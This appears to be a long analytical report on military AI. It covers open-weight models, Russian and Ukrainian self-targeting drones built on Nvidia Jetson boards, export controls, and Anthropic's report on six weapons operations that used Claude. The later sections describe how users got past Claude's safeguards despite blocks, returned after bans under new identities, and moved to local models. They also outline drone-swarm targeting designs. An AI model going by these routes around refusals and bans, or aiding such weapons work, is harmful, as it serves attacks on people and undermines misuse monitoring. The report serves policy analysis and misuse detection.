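Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by many companies, similarly argues that open weights save customers in general from depending on a single provider. Seven of the eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May also signed the letter. Oracle did not, and neither did Anthropic. The signatories have commercial reasons to favour open models, but they concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

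The letter also argues that openness makes AI safer, because many outsiders can look for flaws. Openness also lets an army test the exact model it will use as often as it likes, and no update will change the model afterwards. But testing can miss rare errors, as it can with Claude, and having the weights does not reveal them. An enemy can also download the same model and search for inputs that mislead it, a worry that some Chinese analysts raise about DeepSeek, according to Cheung and Lau. Retraining the model in secret would help, though the new version might keep some of the old weaknesses.

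Open models can also work where there is no network. Google's launch post for Gemma 4 says the small versions run completely offline on devices such as phones and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Chinese military researchers also cite offline use as an advantage of DeepSeek, because jamming often cuts the link between a vehicle and its headquarters.

The main objection to open release is that whatever helps an ally also helps an enemy. Clegg answered that a global open standard would emerge "whether the United States engages or not", and that it should be American. Events have partly supported his argument, since the PLA's recent tenders name DeepSeek, and withholding Llama today would do little to hinder the Chinese military. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown, told Reuters in 2024 that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

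McFaul and Bresnick think the United States can still slow the PLA by restricting chips, because DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and reportedly also on the outputs of American models. Chips are easier to control than weights because manufacturers can count them and customs officers can stop them. But the laboratory that asked for 16 banned H100s evidently expected to get them.

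Because Russia lacks the computing power to train its own large models, it gains more from open release than China does. If only Western companies stopped publishing weights, Russian programmers would still get new versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. They would be limited to the versions they already had only if every developer stopped, including Chinese companies.

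## Consumer computers and vision software in attack drones

The AI that steers an attack drone is usually a small vision model on a cheap computer inside the aircraft, unlike the language models that may help Russian staff officers write orders. Investigators learn about these drone systems by taking wrecks apart, so the evidence does not depend on disclosure by armies or companies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, however, which is at war with Russia and publishes its findings partly to win tighter sanctions.

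### Steering without a radio link

Terminal guidance software only has to track the object that the operator marked, and doesn't need to identify it. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made largely of foam and plywood, has a basic system of this kind, according to CSIS. The system follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or a van, and continues the attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

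A drone that chooses its own target has to recognise kinds of object. Engineers train a vision model on thousands of pictures until it can pick out, say, trucks in new ones. In flight, the model lists the objects it recognises and where they are. A programmer's prewritten rule, such as "attack the nearest truck", then replaces the operator's choice. The drone can also reach the right area without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images.

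Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and camera systems, can do all of this work. It costs a few hundred dollars and contains a graphics processor, which performs many calculations at once, so it can process video with little delay. CSIS notes that advanced vision software can run on other processors, but usually more slowly or less well. A Jetson can follow an object that a person picked or pick one itself, so finding one in a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person picked the object.

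### What investigators can learn from a wreck

Ukraine's security service examines debris as evidence in criminal cases. Ukrinform's *Russian Kh-101 missile may contain up to 250 parts of Western production* reports more than 120,000 inquiries into strikes on civilian sites and critical infrastructure. Military intelligence also studies the parts to trace foreign suppliers and lists them on a public website, War & Sanctions. By August 2026 it had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons, according to *Foreign technology is killing Ukrainians* (2026) by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency.

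Markings on a part identify its maker and model, and sometimes its date of manufacture. They can show that a part left the factory after sanctions began, but not who bought it or how it reached Russia. Secondary reports also sometimes get the dates wrong. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* dates the Jetson that Ukraine found in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile to October 2025. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* gives March 2025 and cites the War & Sanctions site directly, so March is more likely to be right.

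If a wreck has no antenna or modem, nobody was flying the drone by radio when it crashed. A pilot could still have used a fibre-optic cable, though that would normally leave some cable behind. The drone might also have been flying to coordinates entered before launch. A camera makes this less likely, but some drones may use one only to navigate.

The most useful evidence is what is stored on the drone's onboard computer. Pictures of the terrain suggest that the drone navigated by sight, and the code may list the kinds of object its vision model can recognise. The listed objects are not necessarily targets, since a general-purpose model may recognise dogs and bicycles simply because its original developers included them. To show that a drone selects targets, investigators need the part of the program that turns recognition into a decision to attack. Russia could prevent them from reading any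 of this by encrypting the computer.

It can be hard to tell from video of an attack whether software or a human pilot guided the drone. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, says it has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, apparently with help from its vision software. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

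### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a student, 19; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

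The main account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. There it was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, because its makers had trained it to recognise them.

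The officials gave several reasons. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Drones recovered in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. The officials said the computer from the attack was not encrypted, so investigators could see the stored terrain images and read in its code which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

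Reporters could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them debris from two other drones, which had failed to explode, and the Times photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The claim that this drone carried the same equipment and software therefore rests on the word of Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in presenting Russia's weapons as reckless and dependent on smuggled parts. Publishing the relevant code would let outsiders test the officials' conclusion, but it might help other drone builders.

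Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that she considered the Nvidia computer the strongest evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. According to CSIS's own study of Russian drones, however, such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. An Nvidia Jetson could equally run ordinary terminal guidance, so the code would be better evidence.

The crash reveals little about how the drone chose targets, because the drone never reached the petrol station. The three people died because it flew into a building, which a drone following preset coordinates might also have done. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the wall. So the lack of a pilot probably mattered more to the deaths than the drone's ability to pick a tank.

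The description "fully autonomous" is also debatable. A person chose the petrol station, and the software was meant to choose an object within it. No person selected the target if that means the tank, but if it means the whole station, the drone was selecting only an aim point. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, compared a future with such weapons to a "Terminator" film, while Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

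The drone most likely flew without a pilot and would have made a small final choice at a place people had picked. The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that it had no pilot. The rest of this account depends mostly on code that only Ukrainian investigators are known to have read.

Some experts argue that weapons with AI can be safer than bombs and artillery shells, which cannot identify what they will hit. This is true only if the people who train the system want it to spare civilians. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has used these trials to attack military recruitment centres, as well as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. Better vision software would help a drone trained to find propane tanks hit more of them.

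### Three other Russian weapons

Apart from the Zaporizhzhia case, Russia's V2U drone provides the strongest case for autonomous target selection. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. CSIS reports that the drone carries a Jetson Orin and runs YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition model that anyone can download. It concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

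An attack reported in May 2025 is weaker evidence of autonomy than the drones' hardware. According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as a group selecting its target autonomously. But investigators found modems in drones intercepted later, so a remote operator may have ordered the change of plan. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this inference.

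A June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The modems in the early V2Us are consistent with this finding. If Russia removed the operator from the V2U, it probably did so in the second half of 2025.

CSIS wrote in April 2026 that Russia was continuing to develop the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Yet Bondar described the Zaporizhzhia strike three months later as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or if nobody had documented specific deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) widened Bondar's claim to the first deaths of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a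 human in the loop, which the evidence does not support.

The evidence is weaker for the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone. *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), from Ukraine's Main Directorate of Intelligence, lists a Jetson Orin Nano among its parts. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Major General Vladyslav Klochkov went much further on LinkedIn, calling the drone a "digital predator" that finds, ranks and strikes targets without outside commands. Klochkov's own list of parts includes a radio modem, which he said was for sending flight data and communicating with other drones, but a modem might also carry an operator's instructions.

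UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* (2025) describes a Shahed with a Jetson, probably of the same type, that came down that June. Serhii Flesh, who published pictures of the debris, thought operators could guide it from even farther away if Russia used airborne relays. An operator who can see through the drone's camera may well choose the target too. Klochkov's post also criticised slow procurement in Ukraine, which gave him a reason to stress how advanced the Russian weapon was.

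Ukrainian intelligence identified 35 electronic components in Russia's S-71M missile, including an Nvidia Jetson computer and a Chinese camera also found in a Russian drone. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reported that the agency said only that the Jetson "may indicate" the use of AI. HotHardware cites military analysts who think the computer processes the camera's images to detect targets and adjust the missile's course. Without the stored code, it is impossible to tell whether the missile selects targets or only steers more precisely towards one that a planner chose.

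### Ukraine's modules and trials

Ukraine uses terminal guidance on its own drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times in July 2026 that Ukraine was also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets without a pilot. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the drones' attacks.

An earlier Ukrainian trial may have killed people. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report of 10 June 2026, in which a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test from two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports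 that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front with a "Terminator Mode" switched on.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones were to attack whatever they found in a given area. Their software had much more freedom than the Zaporizhzhia drone's, since no person had picked a building or vehicle as the target. A wounded soldier, a medic or a farmer in the area would have been at the same risk as an armed soldier.

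The evidence for the trial is thinner than the evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike. It comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and was speaking two years later. The drones sent back no video, so any knowledge of what they hit must have come from another source, perhaps a second drone. On the other hand, Kokhanovskyy admitted to something that many people would condemn, and he said his company had not repeated it. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that, "for now", needs people only at the last step (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

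If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine used self-targeting drones against people before Russia is known to have done so, which complicates Ukrainian officials' warnings about Russian "killer robots."

The table compares the weapons by what the evidence supports.

| Weapon | Link to an operator | Most likely role of the software | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Molniya | Yes, until jamming or the final approach | Terminal guidance | Little; the system is widespread |
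| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | None, according to investigators | Choosing an object at a site people had picked | Code not public; reporters saw other drones |
| V2U, late 2025 | None found | Choosing targets | The best-known incident came before the versions without modems |
| MS001 | Radio modem | Recognition and guidance; autonomy unproven | The boldest claims come from one general |
| S-71M | Not reported | Unknown, perhaps terminal guidance | Only the parts are public |
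| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | None, according to their maker | Attacking anything found in an area | One maker's word |

Terminal guidance is now produced at scale. CSIS says that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions, and cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025 alone. The reported cases of drones choosing their own targets involve groups of six to ten aircraft, and several of those cases are uncertain. But moving from terminal guidance to autonomous target selection mainly requires a change of software. The Zaporizhzhia drone was a Molniya with a better computer, so an army that already builds thousands of airframes could quickly expand autonomous attacks if it were satisfied with its trials.

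### Where the parts come from

CSIS used the January 2026 version of the Ukrainian intelligence database, which listed more than 5,350 components, to find out who makes the electronics in Russian drones. It kept only the sensors, processors and memory from drones and other unmanned aircraft, because onboard AI needs these three kinds of hardware. More than half of the remaining 705 components came from companies headquartered in the United States.

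| Kind of part | Number identified | Share from US companies | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | About 57% | Switzerland, over 20%; Netherlands, about 8% |
| Memory | 122 | About 69% | Not given |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% | China, about 16%; Japan, just over 15%; Netherlands, just under 14% |

These figures show how much Russia relies on Western electronics, but not how many of its drones use AI. CSIS counted every processor that could in theory run AI functions, but only a few of the 465 may have done so. The database also includes only parts that Ukraine recovered and could identify, so it might be missing chips with scraped-off markings.

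China accounts for less than 9 per cent of the 705 parts by origin, while The Insider reports that, according to Ukrainian authorities, about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China. The second figure measures the supply route, so it can include a chip that an American company designed and a trader in Shenzhen or Hong Kong sold to Russia. CSIS agrees that China is the main channel for such sales, while India has become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology.

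CSIS also left out motors, batteries and airframes. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that most of the V2U's foreign components were Chinese. Most of a drone's parts can be Chinese even if its vision depends on an American processor.

### Export controls and Nvidia's replies

The United States restricts electronics exports to Russia far more tightly than exports to most countries. According to TechSpot, since early 2022 the US has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia and blacklisted hundreds of Russian buyers. HotHardware reports that for other countries, US rules tightly control the powerful chips used in data centres but do not usually bar sales of low-power boards such as the Jetson. A trader can therefore buy a Jetson legally in many countries and break the rules only by sending it on to Russia.

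This gap in the rules has long existed for military research too. TweakTown's *Scientists are now using cheap NVIDIA chips to control hypersonic weapons* describes a Chinese study that controlled the fuel supply of a hypersonic missile engine with an older Jetson module, which US restrictions on exports to China did not cover.

Smugglers relabel Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey, according to TechSpot. US investigators estimated that about $17 million worth reached Russia this way in 2023. The estimate covers all kinds of Nvidia hardware, but $17 million would buy more than 55,000 boards at $300 each.

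Nvidia says it sells Jetsons to "students, developers, and startups", does not sell them in Russia and did not design them for military purposes. After the MS001 discovery in 2025, it told Tom's Hardware that if it found distributors violating export controls, it would "cut off their supply". After the S-71M discovery in August 2026, it promised only "appropriate action" against customers who violated export controls. It added that it could not track products after sale and that used Jetsons were available from many resellers.

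Nvidia's denial of direct sales is credible. According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, the company closed its Russian offices in 2022, and the kind of Jetson in the S-71M came out a year later. The missile's computer therefore cannot have come from pre-war stock.

The suggestion that Russia buys used boards is less persuasive here. The module left the factory in March 2025 at the earliest, and Ukraine had recovered it from a missile by August 2026. In that time, someone would have had to buy, use and resell it and get it to Russia, where engineers would have had to build it into a missile before launch. This is possible, but it seems more likely that an intermediary bought new boards. New boards would also be easier to trace, because Nvidia or a distributor may have a record of the first sale.

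### Who could intervene

A language-model developer cannot enforce its usage policy once such a drone is in the air, because the drone runs somebody else's vision model offline. The developer could intervene only earlier, if an engineer used its language model to write the drone's software, as Russian developers did with Claude.

The developers of the vision software also have little power to keep it out of attack drones. They could prohibit its use in weapons in their licence, but Russia's arms makers already ignore sanctions that carry far heavier penalties than breaching a licence would.

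Nvidia has more options because a Jetson is a physical board that someone has to ship. It could use the markings that Ukraine publishes to find the distributor that first sold each board, and stop supplying any distributor whose boards keep turning up in Russia. Honest distributors would then have a reason to check their customers. But tracing begins only after a weapon has crashed, and the board may have been resold several times by then, so the distributor may have done nothing wrong. A smuggler who loses one source can also turn to another.

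Nvidia could also check buyers before selling, for example by requiring proof of identity for large orders. This would make bulk purchases harder, but the trials in Zaporizhzhia may have needed only dozens of boards, and smugglers could split an order among many buyers. Checking buyers of single boards would burden students and small companies, and a seller on an auction site could still ignore the checks.

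More ambitiously, Nvidia could build a lock into future boards that stops them from working unless they regularly confirm over the internet that they are in a permitted country. But many lawful customers buy a Jetson because it works offline, for example on a farm robot. Smugglers might disguise a board's location or defeat the lock, and it would not affect boards already sold. The lock would also give Nvidia power over every army that uses its boards, including friendly ones. The Pentagon punished Anthropic partly because it feared that a supplier could disable its product during an operation, and armies would object to the lock for the same reason.

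Nvidia could withdraw the product, but it would give up a large civilian market to keep one component out of attack drones. Russia could switch to slower processors or a Chinese substitute, and ordinary terminal guidance needs less computing power anyway. CSIS calls restricting Russia's access to such hardware "a large and complex policy challenge" and notes that commercial parts are hard to block completely.

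Unlike Nvidia, governments can inspect parcels, prosecute smugglers and press Hong Kong or Turkey to act against shell companies. These measures are unlikely to stop the trade, but they can raise the price of each board. At $300 each, boards for all the Molniya-2 drones reportedly launched in September 2025 would have cost about $660,000, a trivial sum for a state at war. But the simplest Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, so adding a Jetson would roughly double its cost, and a board at three times the normal price would quadruple it. Higher prices might therefore keep self-targeting software out of the cheapest and most numerous drones for a while, but not out of cruise missiles.

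## Weapons work found on a developer's own platform

A language-model developer has its best chance of stopping a weapon while an engineer is still using the model to write the weapon's software. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026, describes six operations in which people used Claude for work related to conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. All six used accounts that Anthropic could monitor and close.

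### How Anthropic found and chose the cases

The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Conventional weapons are one of its seven subjects, which also include hacking and fraud. Anthropic calls them a new category of misuse since its previous report in November 2025. Anthropic credits most of the discoveries to internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not explain what prompted those investigations. In one Chinese case, content flagged by its safeguards helped identify the user.

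Anthropic picked these cases as the most "notable and novel" and warns that they aren't typical. It does not say how many accounts it has banned for weapons work or how many weapons requests it has blocked. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) also notes the lack of broader figures on the scale of misuse. The six cases could be most of what Anthropic found or a tiny fraction of it. If next year's report described twelve, the increase might reflect more weapons work or just better detection.

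The six groups used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the published weapons cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Stronger safeguards may have kept weapons builders from using those models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some who did.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks the models' growing ability has created new risks. In an interview reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), he said that someone trying to optimise a drone or a missile's software a year earlier would have found that "the models just wouldn't be as good at that task". Anthropic's companion simulation tests support his view.

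### The six operations

The last column of the table is partly inference. Anthropic reports the Yemeni toolkit and the Chinese researcher's local model, but the other entries are work that the users had done and could presumably keep.

| Actor | Task | How far it got | What the safeguards did | What survived the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering cell, Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Blocked many requests, but not all | Code and an offline simulation toolkit |
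| Freelance team, Russia | Software for a self-targeting drone swarm | Simulations; code on real boards | No blocks reported | Code in the team's own files |
| Defence researcher, China | Software for planning attacks on radars and air defences | About 16 modules, in 12 versions | Flagged some content; no blocks reported | The software and a local model connected to it |
| Probable defence manufacturer, China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon | More than 200 pages, and parts of the control software | No blocks reported | Documents and code |
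| Procurement manager, Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Tender documents and supplier contacts | No blocks reported | Documents and contacts |
| Defence intelligence writer, China | Reports on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings and a 23-page report | No blocks reported | The reports |

The Chinese researcher's software belongs to the "target" step of the kill chain. It ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then worked out which to suppress first and how to assign jamming missions over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Armed forces routinely model wars they may never fight, so this does not prove that anyone was preparing an attack. Anthropic found signs linking the user to the Academy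 of Military Sciences, the Chinese army body whose researchers had earlier adapted Meta's Llama into a military chatbot.

Claude mainly helped with documents for the anti-torpedo project. The user had it draft the proposal and then play a hostile expert who criticised each version. A manufacturer must get a proposal approved before it can build anything, so help with documents can speed up a weapon's development even if the weapon contains no code written by the model.

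The table's last two cases are further from weapons development. The intelligence writer worked from public sources and wanted to identify a component in a foreign microwave weapon so that Chinese specialists could copy or counter the weapon. A think-tank analyst in Washington might ask Claude many of the same questions. Each of the Russian procurement manager's requests also looked ordinary on its own, as Anthropic concedes, but the same user had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A single request for a price quote would have given Claude little reason to refuse, but an investigator reading the whole account could see the purpose.

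Anthropic's chapter on hacking describes another weapons-related case, in which Russian spies copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. According to Martin, they then used Claude to work out how the system was built.

### The Russian drone swarm

The Russian freelancers called their project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They wanted a swarm of first-person-view attack drones that could fight without pilots, and they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test the software.

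The drones would share a memory and keep coordinating when parts of the system failed. A small language model on board would choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. Other software would steer the drone to its target by camera and decide when to detonate. The team also worked on locating enemy drone operators from their control signals.

The team trained a vision model on combat footage from Ukraine to teach the drones what to attack. The model sorted possible targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian equipment on the friendly list. One of the target classes was "person", and Anthropic mentions no class for civilians. The drones could select a target and detonate without anyone's approval, so the finished swarm would have been a fully autonomous weapon.

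The work began in mid-May 2026 and was unfinished when Anthropic stopped it, which happened by the end of August. By then the team had run simulations, loaded low-level code onto development boards and set up small computers for the system. Its usual practice target was a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region. Anthropic does not mention any flight or connect the project to the drones that Ukraine has recovered from the battlefield.

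Anthropic believes the group was a small team with ties to a regional university, not a state body, and that it took both civilian and military jobs. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the group did only ordinary freelance work. The members claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology programmes. One was the Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes as a rough counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic could not verify the claims, and freelancers have a reason to exaggerate their backing.

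This case is a practical counterexample to OpenAI's argument that hosting models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons. Claude runs in the cloud, but the team used it to write software for drones that would have carried a different, smaller model.

Full autonomy is also one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic relied on a contract and could not see what users did. On its own platform it could examine the conversations, but it stopped the work only after the team had code running on hardware.

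### The rocket cell in Yemen

The cell in northern Yemen worked on three weapons projects. The first was a guided rocket with a cheap flight computer, comparable to the one in a phone, that was meant to home in on its target at the end of its flight. The second was a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Israel. The third was a planned family of missiles the cell called "R2000", including a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Only the rocket is known to have reached a field test.

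Anthropic found that the cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The members already had some expertise and access to hardware, so Claude mainly supplied programming labour.

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but the members still got enough help to adapt an open-source autopilot, write control software and simulate a flight. They then fired a guided rocket. Within hours they were using Claude again to try to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic does not report the cause, which could have been the motor or a loose cable rather than the guidance code.

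Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies. However, the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The members can use these tools to test changes to their guidance code without firing a rocket each time.

The ban probably still slowed the cell's work. A simulator can show that a rocket would miss, but the cell had been using Claude to find the mistake and write the correction. How much time it lost depends on whether it found another model or hired programmers, and Anthropic can observe neither. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but says its view of the overall programme is limited.

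### What the blocks and bans achieved

A partial block is less effective against software work than it might be against some other dangerous projects. If a model withholds one piece of code, a competent engineer can write that piece or get it elsewhere, and still use everything the model has already supplied. The block delays the project but may not stop it.

Blocked requests can also alert investigators. According to the biology chapter of Anthropic's report, in May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that was giving researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic does not describe how much blocked requests contributed to the weapons investigations.

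Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to a group, and says this "shut down the whole operation" in the four development cases. The bans can only have shut down the groups' work on Claude. In the Yemen case, the ban did not affect the rockets, the engineers or the simulation tools. Anthropic may also have missed some accounts.

Bans also do not always last. Anthropic banned the operator of the biology platform in May, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again under new identities and using other, more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic has added monitoring to catch the Russian procurement manager and the Chinese intelligence writer if they return. It does not report whether anyone in the six weapons cases has tried to return.

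Before the ban, the Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences had already connected the planning software to a separate model running on an internal network. That model was presumably weaker than Claude, or the researcher would have had little reason to go to the trouble of using Claude. The ban may therefore have slowed further development, but the existing software could keep working with the local model.

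Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for weapons development, which may catch the next team earlier.

### Disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

No other large developer appears to have published a comparable account of people building conventional weapons with its models. OpenAI regularly reports on misuse, but its recent examples are mostly about propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of Chinese accounts that wrote social media posts about data centres and tariffs, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about a fake research institute.

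Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reports that Iranian state hacking groups asked the company's Gemini model about particular drones, anti-drone systems, Israel's missile defences and ways to jam F-35 fighters. At least some of this was translation and explanation of public information, and Google did not report that anyone had built a weapon. Google has continued to concentrate on hackers, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) is about attackers who use AI agents.

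Google's method would have missed most of the people in Anthropic's cases. For its 2025 report, Google examined the Gemini activity of government-backed groups it already knew as hackers or propagandists, so it would not have examined a freelance drone programmer or a rocket engineer with no history of hacking.

Microsoft has published research on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks by the Russian spies in Anthropic's report. It also cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after press reports. Neither disclosure concerned a user building a weapon.

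It's unlikely that all weapons builders prefer Claude, though many may. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such users may use different models at different stages of their work. When Anthropic found the same groups on other companies' platforms, it shared its findings with those companies, so some of them may have cases of their own.

The companies' rules may explain part of the silence. Google and Microsoft don't specifically ban weapons development in their rules for customers, so their investigators have less reason to search for it. OpenAI explicitly forbids it, so its silence must have another explanation. The company may not have looked, may have found nothing notable, or may have chosen not to publish its findings.

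### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic is the only source for the six weapons cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* and other news reports repeat Anthropic's findings without adding independent evidence. For several of the hacking cases, Anthropic published technical traces that other security teams can compare with activity on their own networks. It published little comparable evidence for the weapons cases, and nobody outside the company can read the conversations.

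Anthropic also has reasons to publish such cases. Catching weapons builders makes the company look vigilant, and their choice of Claude makes the product look powerful. The report came out about two weeks before a federal appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A company in that position would want to be seen helping national security, although there is no evidence that this motive affected the report's timing or choice of cases.

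All six cases come from countries where an American company loses little by exposing users. Anthropic's public policy also forbids an American start-up from writing targeting code on an ordinary account, but the six include no such case. There may have been none worth publishing, Anthropic may deal with American weapons makers more quietly, or those companies may have negotiated exceptions.

Much of the report is embarrassing to Anthropic. The company admits that Claude helped with a rocket that somebody fired, that its safeguards let some of the requests through, and that a banned operator returned within days. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left those details out, so the basic facts about what users asked Claude to do are fairly credible. Anthropic's conclusions about who the users were and who paid them are less certain, because users can lie to a chatbot,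 and the company itself often writes "likely" or "we assess".

### Detection as a benefit, and its limits

Anthropic argues that developers can now see weapons work much earlier than outsiders used to discover it. Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators have traditionally reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In the Russian case, Anthropic saw the list of target classes while the drones were still a bench project. Investigators in Ukraine can usually read a drone's code only after the drone has crashed, and only if its computer survives and is unencrypted.

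Martin quotes David Agranovich, who worked on Russia at the US National Security Council and is now at Google. Agranovich expected some coverage to blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. He warned that if companies are neither rewarded for sharing such findings nor required to share them, "they'll stop".

Anthropic could see this work because Claude was helping with it. If Claude had refused every request, the Yemeni cell would have had less software, but Anthropic would also have had less to report. The benefit to investigators has to be weighed against the help the cell received, and nobody has measured either.

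Banning an account also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next. Keeping it open could reveal more, but the developer would still be supplying a weapons builder. Anthropic bans the accounts and passes on what it has learned. A banned group can then move to a downloaded model, where no developer can monitor it. Some users never use a hosted service at all. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that run locally.

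The kind of reporting requirement Agranovich suggests could at least make the published evidence less selective. Developers might have to disclose how many accounts they banned for weapons work, how long those accounts had been active and how many of the users came back. Publishing these figures would reveal little about investigators' methods and would help readers judge whether the new classifiers catch weapons builders sooner.

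## Simulation tests of targeting and drone-software ability

Anthropic's investigators could see what weapons builders asked Claude to do, but not how well another model would have helped them. Controlled tests can help with that comparison because every model gets the same task. On 10 September 2026, the same day as the threat report, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a set of controlled tests covering intelligence work and drone software. The team compared four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5) with Chinese open-weight models, mainly Kimi K3, developed by Moonshot.

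### Linking accounts and locating people

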